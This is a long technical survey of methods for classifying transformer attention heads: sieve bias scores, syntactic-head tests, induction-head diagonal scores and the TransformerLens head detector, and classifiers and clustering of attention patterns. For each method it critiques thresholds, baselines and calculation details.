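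After fine-tuning on a task about whether one sentence implies another, the accuracy of BERT's best head on clauses that serve as subjects, as in "What she said surprised them", rose from 48.1% to 63.0%. Htut and colleagues count this as evidence that such training helps heads track distant words. But every percentage they report for this relation is a multiple of one twenty-seventh, so the corpus probably contains only 27 examples of it. The improvement would then be four examples, with the best head chosen anew each time. The rise on adverbial clauses, from 26.6% to 34.5%, is more persuasive because they are more common. A researcher could choose the head on one half of the corpus and score it on the other, to avoid using the same examples for both.

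### One score for every category

These studies use a different score for each category, so their numbers can't say whether a head is more positional than syntactic. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, proposed a single score for all categories. They call the target set an attention sieve and the score a sieve bias score. It is the average weight on the tokens in the target set divided by the average weight on all tokens in the input. Since a token's weights add up to 1, the average over all n tokens is 1/n, and the score simplifies to

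$$\beta = \frac{A/|S|}{1/n} = \frac{nA}{|S|}$$

where A is the total weight on the target set and |S| is the number of tokens in it. A head that attends evenly to everything scores 1.

If an input has 20 tokens and a target set of 4 receives a total weight of 0.6, the average weight is 0.15 in the set and 0.05 over all tokens, so the score is 3. The 16 tokens outside the set share the remaining 0.4, an average of 0.025 each, so tokens in the set receive six times as much attention on average as those outside it. Pande and colleagues incorrectly describe a score of 3 as three times the attention that tokens outside the set receive.

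They defined four target sets. The local set contains the current token and those within two positions of it. The delimiter set contains CLS and SEP, the block set contains the tokens of the same sentence, and the syntactic set contains the words that a parser links to the current one as subject, object, adjective or adverb. They trained their own BERT and fine-tuned it separately on four tasks: two on recognising paraphrases (MRPC and QQP), one on matching questions with answers (QNLI) and one on judging whether a text is positive or negative (SST-2). For each task they computed one score per head and category on each of 1,000 inputs.

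A head receives a label if its average score is significantly above 3. The test is one-tailed because only scores above the threshold count. The p-value, which is the probability of an average at least this high if the true average were 3 or less, must be below 0.05. Each category has its own test, so a head can have several labels or none. Pande and colleagues chose 3 because it is the first whole number above the mean of all the scores, which was about 2.8, but they say a threshold of 2 would also be defensible.

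### What Pande and colleagues found

On average across the four tasks, 73.43% of heads were delimiter heads and 9.37% had no label. An average of 70.9% of syntactic heads were also local heads, ranging from 42.1% to 88.8% between tasks. Heads that ranked high on the local score also tended to rank high on the syntactic score, with a Spearman rank correlation between 0.73 and 0.85 (the maximum is 1). Heads with the subject label often attended to the following tokens, and heads with the object label often attended to the preceding ones. English word order would produce this pattern if subjects and objects attend to their verbs.

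Delimiter heads appeared in almost every layer except the first, and they were often the only kind in the last three. Pande (2021), in a separate account also called *The Heads Hypothesis*, adds that heads that attend to CLS are in the early layers and those that attend to SEP are in the later ones. This agrees with what Clark and colleagues saw in the original BERT. Heads with several labels were most common in the middle layers for three of the tasks and in the early layers for QQP. When the researchers divided the four categories into nine finer ones, one head in the model for matching questions with answers received eight of them.

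Pande and colleagues compared average scores before and after fine-tuning in the first, middle and last four layers. Little changed in the first eight layers. In the last four, the delimiter score fell, mainly because heads attended less to SEP, and the block score rose. They take this as support for the idea that attending to SEP is a way of doing nothing, which fine-tuning reduces. The rise in the block score may not be a separate finding, because a head that attends less to SEP has to attend more to other tokens.

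### What a score of 3 requires

The highest possible value of A is 1, so the score can't exceed n/|S|, the length of the input divided by the size of the target set. The same threshold is therefore much harder to reach for a large target set than for a small one. For an input of 50 tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Target set | Tokens in the set | Share of attention needed for a score of 3 | Highest possible score |
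|---|---|---|---|
| One related word | 1 | 6% | 50 |
| CLS and two SEP tokens | 3 | 18% | 16.7 |
| Two tokens on each side and the current one | 5 | 30% | 10 |
| Own sentence, if it is half of the input | 25 | 150% | 2 |

The score also depends on input length. A head that always gives 40% of its attention to the five nearby tokens scores 1.6 on an input of 20 tokens and 8 on an input of 100. Pande and colleagues compare single-sentence tasks with sentence-pair tasks, so some of the differences they report could simply be due to longer inputs.

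The first row of the table helps explain why so many syntactic heads are also local. A head that ignores grammar and spreads 60% of its attention evenly over the five nearby tokens gives each of them 12%. On an input of 50 tokens, a grammatically related word among those five scores 6 and one further away scores about 0.4. If half of the related words are nearby, the average is 3.2, and the head counts as syntactic. Voita and colleagues would reject such a head because they compare it with a positional rule, whereas the sieve bias score compares it only with even attention. Pande and colleagues rightly conclude that a head that attends to nearby tokens will also attend to grammatically related ones, but their syntactic label doesn't show that a head tracks grammar.

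The last row is a bigger problem, because no head should be able to get the block label. In an input of two equally long sentences, a token whose attention all goes to its own sentence scores 2. The average is no higher when the lengths differ. With sentences of 10 and 40 tokens, the maximum is 5 for tokens in the short sentence and 1.25 for tokens in the long one, which again averages 2 over all 50 tokens. Leaving CLS and SEP out of the two sentences raises the maximum average only slightly, to about 2.1 for an input of this length. Yet Pande and colleagues report block heads in all three tasks that use pairs of sentences, and in every layer for MRPC.

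They may have combined the token scores differently. Averaging within each sentence first and then across the two gives 3.1 for the example with 10 and 40 tokens, which is above the threshold. This would hardly work for MRPC, though, because its paired sentences are possible paraphrases and usually similar in length.

Another possibility is padding, the empty tokens that programs add to make all inputs the same length. If an input has 40 real tokens but n is 128 because it includes padding, every score is 3.2 times too high. The limit for block heads would then be 6.4, but a head that attended evenly to all the real tokens would score 3.2 on every target set and receive every label. Pande and colleagues say that evenly spread attention gives a score of about 1, which is true only if n excludes padding. Neither their paper nor Pande's account mentions padding or explains how the scores of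 single tokens become one score per input, so the question remains open. The same formula produced the other labels, so the shares of delimiter heads and unlabelled heads are also uncertain.

### What the significance test adds

Pande and colleagues introduced the test because scores vary a lot between inputs, and a few very high values can raise an average. They show one head that fails the test even though its average is above 3. Such cases must be rare in their data. In a test of this kind, the p-value is below 0.5 whenever the average is above 3, so the test and a simple cut-off at 3 give different results only when the p-value is between 0.05 and 0.5. Only 1.8% of all their p-values were between 0.05 and 0.95, so comparing the average with 3 would have given the same result for at least 98% of the decisions.

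The test also doesn't establish that a head behaves consistently, although it was partly meant to. A head could score 1 on 800 inputs and 15 on the other 200. Its average would be 3.8, which with 1,000 inputs is far enough above 3 to pass easily. The head would get the label even though it shows no preference for the target set on four out of five inputs. The share of inputs on which a head scores above 3 would be a better measure of consistency.

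Classifying 144 heads into four categories on four tasks takes 2,304 tests. At a cut-off of 0.05, about 115 of them would produce a label by chance if every true average were exactly 3. Pande and colleagues describe no correction for this. It probably matters little, because very few p-values were near the cut-off, and the choice of threshold and target sets affects the labels far more.

### Syntactic heads in generative models

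The syntactic scores need some changes for models such as GPT-2, in which tokens can't attend to later ones. For nearly all the relations that Clark and colleagues tested in BERT, the best score came from words attending to their parents. In GPT-2, an English subject usually can't attend to its verb, because the verb comes later, so researchers have to look for attention from the verb back to the subject.

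Ryu and Lewis (2021) used Voita and colleagues' rule to find four heads in GPT-2 small (2.9, 3.6, 4.3 and 6.0) that link verbs to their subjects, as *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) reports. To qualify, a head had to beat a baseline that always picks the word just before the verb. When Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend to a different noun, the model's predictions still fitted the true subject better on average, so a head can meet the criterion without the model depending on it.

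Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, adapted the method of Clark and colleagues to GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models released with copies saved during training. For each word, they looked for the strongest attention weight to an earlier word or from a later one. Weights in the two directions aren't directly comparable. The tenth token of a text divides its attention among ten tokens, giving each 0.1 on average, but with inputs of 1,024 tokens it receives only about 0.002 on average from each later token. Aoyama and Wilcox also rescaled the weights to correct for this and got similar results.

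They then picked the best head for each relation and averaged the accuracies, giving common relations more weight. In Pythia this score rose suddenly after about 512 million tokens of training, and the models' results on a test of grammatical judgement improved immediately afterwards. Chen and colleagues had seen the same sequence in BERT-style models in 2024. However, the score doesn't subtract a positional baseline, so it would also rise if heads were merely learning to attend to neighbouring tokens.

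*Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) studies InternLM, a generative model, and uses a similar name for a different measure. It takes pairs of words linked as subject, object or modifier and examines tokens that come after both. When such a token attends to one word of the pair, the head scores higher if its OV circuit makes the other word more likely as the next token. The later token need not have any grammatical relation to either word, so a head could score highly on this measure and fail every test that Voita, Clark or Htut and their colleagues used.

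## Scores on repeated random tokens for previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads

Heads are hard to tell apart on ordinary text because position and grammar overlap and many passages never repeat a phrase. Researchers therefore draw a list of T random tokens and feed it to the model twice in a row. Grammar and meaning don't help the model predict the next token, but in the second copy it can look up what followed the same token in the first.

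GPT-2 small predicts repeated random tokens well. Neel Nanda tests this in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for an open-source library for studying language models. He runs the model on ten lists of 50 random tokens, with each list repeated once. The average prediction error drops sharply where the second copy begins.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give another reason for using random tokens. In an article about Michael Jordan, a head might attend from "Michael" to an earlier "Jordan" only because the two words often appear together in the training data. It would look like an induction head even though its attention didn't depend on what followed "Michael" earlier in the article. Random tokens have no such associations, so a head can't pass the test this way. A head that relies on position alone can still sometimes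 pass.

### Three diagonals

If the list has T tokens, the earlier copy of the current token is T positions back. The token that followed it is one position closer. Each type of head therefore has its own diagonal in the attention pattern, and its score is the average weight along that diagonal:

$$\text{previous-token} = \text{mean of } a_{i,\,i-1}$$

$$\text{duplicate-token} = \text{mean of } a_{i,\,i-T}$$

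$$\text{induction} = \text{mean of } a_{i,\,i-T+1}$$

The second and third averages cover only positions i in the second copy, because tokens in the first copy have no earlier occurrence.

Suppose the input is a start token followed by x y z x y z, so T is 3. An imaginary head produces the pattern below, with positions in brackets and induction targets in bold.

| Current token | start (0) | x (1) | y (2) | z (3) | x (4) | y (5) | z (6) |
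|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start (0) | 1.00 | | | | | | |
| x (1) | 0.90 | 0.10 | | | | | |
| y (2) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | | | | |
| z (3) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | | | |
| x (4) | 0.10 | 0.05 | **0.70** | 0.10 | 0.05 | | |
| y (5) | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | **0.80** | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| z (6) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The second x attends to the first y, the second y to the first z, and the second z to the x that follows the first z. The induction score is (0.70 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.70. The duplicate-token score is 0.05, because the weights one column to the left are all 0.05. The previous-token score is 0.23, the average of six weights (0.90, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15).

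Most of that 0.23 comes from the first x, where the head has nothing to match and so attends to the start token, which is also the previous token. Without this weight, the previous-token score falls to 0.10.

The induction score also depends on which positions are averaged. The diagonal two steps back includes the weights from the first y to the start token (0.80) and from the first z to the first x (0.05), and neither token is an induction target. Averaging the whole diagonal would therefore give 0.59 instead of 0.70. Nanda's code averages the whole diagonal, but his input has no start token, so only one of the 51 weights is not on an induction target, which can shift the score by at most 0.02.

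Even a head that spreads its attention evenly over all visible tokens scores above zero. With 50 random tokens and no start token, its induction score is about 0.014, which is a reasonable baseline.

### Why one list length is not enough

When the repeated block is T = 2 tokens long, the induction target is i − 2 + 1 = i − 1, which is the previous token. In "x y x y", the second x should attend to the first y in both an induction head and a previous-token head, so no score can separate the two types on this input.

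More generally, a head that always looks T − 1 tokens back gets a perfect induction score at that T, whatever the tokens are. Such heads exist, at least for short distances. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes one in the first layer of a small two-layer model without feed-forward networks. It attends most to the token two positions back. When the model receives only positions and no token information, the head puts about 0.59 of its attention there, 0.28 on the previous token and 0.10 on the token three back. With the tokens included, the peak is lower and broader. At T = 3 this head would look like a weak induction head, but it can't be one, because induction needs information from a head in an earlier layer and this head is in the first.

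Changing T separates the types, because a positional head keeps its distance and an induction head has to change it. These are the induction scores that idealised heads would get on inputs without a start token:

| Head | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 10 | T = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always attends one token back | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always attends two tokens back | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spreads its attention evenly | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
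| Perfect induction head | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who tests several lengths should check the lowest score as well as the average. The head that looks two tokens back averages 0.5 over T = 3 and T = 10, which would pass many cut-offs. Long lists are safer than short ones because a head is unlikely to look back a fixed distance of exactly 49 tokens (T = 50), and because evenly spread attention scores close to zero.

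The duplicate-token score has the same weakness. At T = 1, its target is the previous token, and at any other T, a head that always attends T tokens back would score highly.

### Prefix matching and copying

The diagonal scores measure only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by both its attention and its output on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

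Their wording of the first property is confusing. They describe the targets as tokens "followed by" the current token, which would be the tokens before its earlier copies. They then add that the head attends to the token that induction would predict next, and only this second description fits what they call induction.

To measure prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, repeat the list four times and put a start token in front. They average the weights from each token to its targets in the earlier copies, and then average over ten such inputs. If the first average runs over single weights, as their description implies, even a perfect head can't score above 0.5. Tokens in the second, third and fourth copies have one, two and three targets respectively, which makes 25 + 50 + 75 = 150 targets. Each token's weights sum to 1, so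 the total weight on those targets is at most 75. Adding up each token's weights before averaging would raise the limit to 1. A cut-off chosen for one version therefore doesn't carry over to the other, or to a test with two copies.

The copying score uses 25 random tokens without repetition. The researchers convert the head's contribution to the residual stream directly into changes in the logits, skipping any later layers. They subtract the average change, set negative values to zero, and compare the increase for the attended token with those for all tokens in the sample. After rescaling, the score is 1 if the head raises only the attended token's logit and −1 if it raises only the logits of other tokens.

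They also score previous-token heads, but on a passage of training text, as the average weight one token back.

Olsson and colleagues checked both scores against the heads' weight matrices in their small models without feed-forward networks. The copying score agreed well with a measure of whether a head's OV circuit tends to map a token to itself. The prefix-matching score agreed well with a measure of how strongly the QK circuit matches the current token against the output of previous-token heads in earlier layers. This is good evidence that the scores detect the intended mechanism in those models. Olsson and colleagues say the same analysis is much more complicated in large models with feed-forward networks, which is why they defined induction heads by behaviour.

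Heads with the highest prefix-matching scores were especially likely to have positive copying scores too. Some high-scoring heads don't, so leaving out the copying test can mislabel them as induction heads. A second TransformerLens notebook, which uses only the three diagonals, describes its test as superficial and notes that it also finds "anti-induction heads". These attend to the right token but make it less likely, as heads 10.7 and 11.10 do with names.

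### TransformerLens's head detector

The diagonals work only if the repeated copy is a known distance away. TransformerLens also has a detector that builds the target set from the text itself, so it accepts any input. According to the documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module*, the user supplies a text and either the name of one of the three head types or a detection matrix. This matrix has the same shape as the attention pattern and contains the attention weights the user expects.

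The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) builds the three standard matrices as follows:

- For previous-token heads, it puts a 1 in every cell just below the main diagonal and a 0 everywhere else.
- For duplicate-token heads, it puts a 1 wherever an earlier token is identical to the current one.
- For induction heads, it takes the duplicate-token matrix and shifts every 1 one column to the right.

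In the seven-token example, the induction matrix has three 1s, shown in bold above. In "very very good", the shift moves the 1 for the second "very" onto the main diagonal, so the token becomes its own target. This fits the definition because the second "very" follows the first.

The detector offers two measures of how well an attention pattern a matches a detection matrix d. For a text of n tokens, they are

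$$\text{mul} = \frac{\sum_{ij} a_{ij}\, d_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} a_{ij}} \qquad\qquad \text{abs} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{ij} |a_{ij} - d_{ij}|$$

The default, "mul", is the share of the head's attention that falls on the targets. "Abs" is 1 minus the average difference per row between the pattern and the matrix. The documentation describes this difference as a mean over single cells, but the code multiplies that mean by n, which gives the average per row.

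For the example head, the weight on the targets is 2.1 and the total weight is 7, so the "mul" score is 0.30. This is lower than the head's diagonal score of 0.70 because the four rows without a target add to the total weight but can't add to the weight on the targets. A perfect induction head would score 3/7, or 0.43, on this input, and just under 0.5 on a long list repeated once. On a page of prose in which few tokens recur, every head's induction score will be low. Users therefore can't compare "mul" scores between texts without knowing how many rows in each text have a target.

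The documentation recommends "mul" for quick exploration and "abs" for precise work, but with the three standard matrices and no further options, both rank the heads in the same order. Let S be the weight on the targets and K the number of 1s in the matrix. The weights on the targets fall short of 1 by a total of K − S, and the weight outside the targets is n − S, so the absolute differences add up to K + n − 2S. The "abs" score is therefore 2S/n − K/n, which is twice the "mul" score minus K/n, and K/n is the same for every head. The example head gets 0.60 − 0.43 = 0.17.

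The rankings can differ when the user excludes some of the attention. One option excludes weights on the start token, and another excludes each token's weight on itself. Under "mul", the excluded weights are removed from both the numerator and the denominator. Under "abs", the differences in those cells count as zero, but the code still divides by n.

For comparison with the example head, a second imaginary head attends almost entirely to the start token. It gives that token all its weight in the first copy, and in the second copy it gives 0.90 to the start token and 0.10 to the induction target.

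| Head | "mul" | "abs" | "mul", start token excluded | "abs", start token excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example head | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Second head | 0.04 | −0.34 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

With the start token excluded, "mul" ranks the second head first because all of its remaining attention, though small, goes to the targets. "Abs" ranks it second because each target receives 0.10 where the matrix has 1. Which ranking is more useful depends on whether a weight of 0.10 is enough to matter for the head's output, which can't be determined from attention weights alone.

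The two measures can also rank heads differently when the detection matrix contains fractions. Suppose a researcher expects a token to give 0.2 of its attention to X and 0.8 to Y. "Abs" ranks a head that does exactly this above one that gives everything to Y. "Mul" ranks the second head higher, because it scores the first 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 and the second 1 × 0.8 = 0.80. The program therefore prints a warning when a user combines "mul" with fractions.

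Two details of the April 2026 code can change results without warning. If the user passes a list of texts and the name of a standard head type, the program ignores the user's choice of measure and exclusions and scores each text with the default settings. When "mul" excludes some weights, it overwrites them with zeros in the stored attention pattern, so a second score computed from the same saved patterns will use the altered values.

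### Thresholds and the start token

None of these scores has a natural cut-off. Olsson and colleagues describe their measurements as a continuum, with a clear subset of heads far above chance. That subset stands out more sharply in their small models than in their large ones, so a cut-off that clearly separates it from the other heads in a small model may divide heads with similar scores in a large one.

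The choice of cut-off can change a head's label. In the second TransformerLens notebook, which uses lists of 100 tokens, head 2.2 of GPT-2 small has a previous-token score of 0.482, so it is a previous-token head at a cut-off of 0.4 and has no label at 0.5. Head 0.1 has a duplicate-token score of 0.132, about nineteen times what an even spread of attention would give, yet most of its attention goes elsewhere. A relative rule, such as labelling the top tenth of heads, needs no fixed cut-off, but it labels a tenth of the heads in every model, even one with no such heads.

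Attention to the start token can lower scores as well as raise them. In the two-layer model with the look-back-two head, the clearest previous-token head, head 0.3, splits most of its attention on random tokens between the previous token and the start token, and gives about 0.07 each to the current token and the one two back. Its score is therefore well below 1, although anyone looking at its pattern would call it a previous-token head.

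Leaving out the start token can be worse. The developers of this model trained it with a start token before every text. When the pair A B came right after the start token and A appeared again later, the model gave B a probability of 0.055 on average. When the input began with A instead, the probability was 0.0000072, and the induction head's attention pattern changed accordingly. A test without the start token would therefore have missed this head for any pair that begins the input.

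Olsson and colleagues made a related mistake by forgetting the start token in their copying test. They note that some heads that do prefix matching on real text score unusually low on test sequences without one. Nanda warns in his notebook that his small models will probably break without a start token, but his induction test uses only random tokens. That works for GPT-2 small. He also notes that the analysis can be rerun on another model by changing the model's name, but anyone who does this with one of his small models would need to add the token first.

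### Behavioural and mechanistic induction heads

*Some common confusion about induction heads* (Variengien, 2023) argues that people often mix up two definitions of "induction head". Elhage and colleagues define it by the two-head mechanism they found in two-layer models, while Olsson and colleagues define it by behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head in layer 28 of a large model that passes the repeated-token test meets the second definition, but its scores don't establish that it works the way Elhage and colleagues described.

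Other mechanisms could produce the same scores. The earlier head might look further back than one token, so the induction head matches two or three tokens before copying. Variengien also mentions that a model could find the position of the earlier copy and add one to it, without any previous-token head.

Even in two-layer models, the simple mechanism is incomplete. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that his group had replaced each head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%, so the name describes that head's attention almost completely. For the induction head, attention to the start token and to exact one-token matches recovered about 65%, and adding two-token matches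 recovered another 10%, which leaves about a quarter of the effect of its attention unexplained. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' lower scores come from a different test, which also limited what the heads could read.

The larger worry is that random tokens show only a small part of what a head does. Variengien suspects that some heads do complicated things with natural text and fall back on induction when the input has no other structure. For example, Olsson and colleagues report that some heads that pass their test also attend from a word to the matching place in an earlier translation of the same sentence, even when the word order differs. Random-token scores cannot detect this because the sequences contain nothing to translate and the scores count only identical tokens as matches.

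GPT-2 small has a clearer case of the same two scores putting heads with different roles into one class. Variengien points out that heads 5.5, 6.9, 9.6 and 9.9 are all in the top tenth for both prefix matching and copying. In the sentences about Mary and John, 9.6 and 9.9 are the heads that copy "Mary". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 act earlier, at the second "John". They attend to the word after the first "John", and other heads pass on the information that "John" is a repeat, so that 9.6 and 9.9 avoid it. Nanda finds it odd that the model uses induction heads here, because detecting the repeat doesn't require information about what followed the first "John", and the model has a duplicate-token head, 3.0, that can detect it. He guesses that the model reuses heads it already had.

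The test can also miss heads that depend on earlier text. A reply under Variengien's post describes an unpublished experiment that replaced the distant context for one head at a time with text from another document. Some heads in GPT-2 small needed the real context even though their induction scores were low. Nobody had yet worked out what these heads do, so it is unclear whether they perform a form of induction that random tokens don't trigger.

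Variengien still considers the scores useful for finding heads that process context, which seems right because they take little compute and rule out most other explanations for the attention pattern. They don't show whether the model relies on a head that passes, which Olsson and colleagues tested by ablation in their small models.

### Differences among induction heads

With only two copies of a list, each token has a single induction target, so the test can't show which earlier copy a head attends to most when there are several. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, examined this in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They compared all the other heads with head 15.4, which has a typical induction pattern, and found a cluster of similar heads in the same layer.

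They then repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times. Head 15.1 attended mainly to the most recent earlier copy, head 15.6 to the first, and head 15.4 to all of them about equally. Head 15.7 also attended to all the copies, but included the tokens around the expected target.

Head 15.6 prefers the first copy, and if it attended only there, it would score just 1/6 on the induction diagonal, because the first copy is also the latest one in only one of the six repeats. Head 15.1 prefers the latest copy and would score 1 if it attended only there. Both would get the same prefix-matching score from Olsson and colleagues' method, which counts attention to targets in every earlier copy.

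Saanum and Schulz next scrambled the word order in the third copy, and heads 15.4 and 15.7 almost stopped attending to it. In a harder test, they showed three scrambled versions of the phrase three times each, in random order. Every token now had several successors, and only those from the same version predicted what came next. Most of the heads attended more to the matching version. Head 15.7 spread its attention over all versions during the first three phrases and then switched to the matching one. Saanum and Schulz take this switch as a sign of learning within the text, perhaps driven by prediction errors.

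A simpler explanation for much of this is that these heads match several preceding tokens instead of one, as Olsson and colleagues often saw in induction heads. Such a head would not attend to a scrambled copy, because the preceding tokens no longer match. It would also appear undiscriminating at first, since each version has no earlier match the first time it appears. The evidence so far is heatmaps for variations on one phrase in one model, which show that these heads differ but not why.

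## Classifiers and clustering trained on attention patterns

A pattern score can only find categories that someone has already thought of, because a researcher has to name the target set first. The alternative is to give a program the whole attention pattern, as a picture or a list of numbers, and have it sort patterns by their overall shape. The program can learn from human-labelled examples, or it can group similar patterns for researchers to name later.

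### A classifier trained on 400 labelled patterns

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 attention patterns by hand, then trained a convolutional neural network to label more. This is a standard type of image classifier that slides small filters across a picture to detect local shapes such as lines. Their network had eight convolutional layers and assigned each pattern to one of five classes: vertical, diagonal, both vertical and diagonal, block, or heterogeneous. They ran it on up to 1,000 examples per task. The estimated share of heterogeneous patterns ranged from 32% for MRPC to 61% for QQP, although both tasks involve recognising paraphrases.

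The network's F1 score on the labelled patterns was 0.86. For a single class, F1 combines precision P, the share of patterns given a label that deserve it, with recall R, the share of patterns deserving the label that get it:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Kovaleva and colleagues don't say how they averaged the scores across the five classes. An average weighted by class size could hide poor results on a rare class.

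The network reproduces most of the researchers' labels, but the score doesn't establish how well it labels new patterns, because the paper mentions no held-out examples and a network of this kind can partly memorise 400 pictures. The paper also doesn't report how often two people would give the same picture the same label, which matters because a faint diagonal beside a strong vertical line could reasonably go into either of two classes.

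Kovaleva and colleagues call the heterogeneous share an upper bound on the heads that could capture structure beyond neighbouring tokens and separators. Classification errors alone could make the true heterogeneous share higher than the estimate. Suppose the network recognises 86% of heterogeneous patterns and mislabels 10% of the others as heterogeneous. The true share would then be 67% when the estimate is 61%, and 29% when the estimate is 32%.

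A bigger problem is that an informative head can look vertical. For a sentence with one object, the attention map of BERT's head 8-10 could be mostly a vertical line at SEP, with a single cell linking the object to its verb.

### Measuring shapes with formulas

Some shapes are simple enough to measure without training a classifier. Yang, Liu and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers*, studied models trained on recorded speech, in which the input is a series of short frames of sound instead of tokens. For a recording of T frames, they defined globalness, verticality and diagonality as

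$$G = \frac{1}{T}\sum_q H(a_q) \qquad V = -H\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_q a_q\Big) \qquad D = -\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_q\sum_k |q-k|\,a_{qk}$$

Here a_q is the row of weights for frame q, and H is entropy. They averaged each measure over many recordings. G is high when each frame spreads its attention widely. V is high when all frames attend to the same few places, because averaging the rows then still gives a concentrated result. D is the average distance between a frame and the frames it attends to, divided by T and with the sign reversed. For 100 frames, five idealised heads would get these values:

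| Head | G | V | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its attention evenly | 4.61 | −4.61 | −0.33 |
| Always attends to the first frame | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Always attends to a middle frame | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Each frame attends to itself | 0 | −4.61 | 0 |
| Each frame attends one frame back | 0 | −4.59 | −0.01 |

The three measures have different scales, so Yang and colleagues ranked all heads on each one and labelled each head by the measure on which it ranked highest. Every head therefore gets a label, which depends on the other heads in the model. Even in a model without diagonal heads, some head will rank first for diagonality. In *Probing self-attention in self-supervised speech models for cross-linguistic differences*, Gopinath and Rodriguez (2024) reused the formulas and noticed a few intermediate types, such as heads that looked both vertical and diagonal.

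*Branchformer* (2022), a paper on speech recognition, uses a different diagonality measure, which divides each frame's average distance by the largest distance possible for that frame. This puts all heads on a scale from 0 to 1. Both measures still depend on recording length, so a head that looks five frames back in a 500-frame recording gets about the same score as one that looks one frame back in a 100-frame recording.

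Yang and colleagues also removed heads in order of their score on each measure. Removing the 24 most diagonal heads made the model much worse at reconstructing sound, recognising phonemes (the basic sounds of speech) and recognising speakers. Removing the most global heads did the least harm. Phoneme recognition improved again as they removed heads further down the diagonality ranking. They explain that the heads after the first 24 were more vertical or global than diagonal, so a head can rank high for diagonality without being mainly diagonal.

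In *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) measure shapes in the attention patterns of current language models such as Qwen3-8B. They mark every cell whose weight exceeds a threshold. The diagonal score is the share of marked cells whose neighbour one step down and one step right is also marked. They use this score to pick "anchor heads", in which tokens attend to themselves, and "copy heads", which link a phrase to an earlier copy. The score can't distinguish these two types because it doesn't depend on where the diagonal is.

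Nguyen and colleagues' vertical score also appears to have a mistake. As printed, it tests for a marked neighbour in the next column of the same row, which detects horizontal lines, while the printed horizontal score detects vertical ones. Either the paper swaps the two formulas or the heads selected by their vertical scores aren't the ones they describe.

### Clustering the heads of BERT

Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, clustered the 384 heads of a large BERT model without labelled examples. They described each head by 21 numbers: its average attention to the current token, CLS, SEP, commas, full stops and 16 windows at increasing distances. Each window covers a sixteenth of the input's length, so in a 160-token input the nearest window reaches about ten tokens in either direction.

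The researchers averaged these numbers over 1,000 question-answering passages, then grouped the heads with k-means. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the heads, assigns each head to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its heads, and repeats until the groups stop changing. With four centres, it produced the clusters below. The last two columns show BERT's question-answering accuracy when the researchers set all attention weights in a cluster to zero or replaced them with equal weights. The unmodified model scored 82.85%.

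| Cluster | Heads | Main targets | Accuracy with zero weights | Accuracy with even weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 | Distant tokens | 79.92% | 74.68% |
| Diagonal | 102 | Nearby tokens | 4.59% | 1.27% |
| Dense and vertical | 131 | Distant and special tokens | 73.33% | 9.13% |
| Vertical | 51 | Special tokens and punctuation | 81.42% | 53.17% |

The head counts follow from the percentages in the paper, with the share of diagonal heads corrected from 25.56% to 26.56%, or 102 heads. The printed share doesn't correspond to a whole number of heads, and with it the four shares add up to only 98.99%. The corrected share fixes both problems.

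Guan and colleagues refitted the clusters ten times on random halves of their data, and between 94% and 96% of heads stayed in the same cluster every time, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual passages. It is weaker evidence that BERT has four natural types of head, because k-means can also divide evenly spread points in nearly the same places each time. Three and five clusters were stable too. The researchers chose four because a two-dimensional plot of the heads showed four groups and people could interpret them.

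The clusters resemble Kovaleva and colleagues' classes, but the two results are only partly independent. Guan and colleagues included special tokens among their features because earlier work had found vertical lines at those tokens in attention maps. Their windows combine preceding and following tokens, so the clusters can't separate previous-token heads from next-token heads.

The dense and diagonal clusters are almost the same size, so their ablations are easy to compare. Zeroing the dense heads lowered performance by about 3 percentage points, and zeroing the diagonal heads lowered it by 78. The exact weights in dense heads seem to matter, because spreading attention evenly in these heads did more harm than zeroing the heads. Guan and colleagues conclude that the weights are trivial, since spreading attention evenly lowered performance by less than ten points.

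Clark and colleagues compared each pair of BERT heads without choosing features. At every token, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the two heads' rows of attention weights. The divergence is zero when the rows are identical and grows as they overlap less. They added up the divergences and drew a map in which similar heads lie close together. Because this method compares attention token by token, it distinguishes previous-token heads from next-token heads, which Guan and colleagues' features cannot do.

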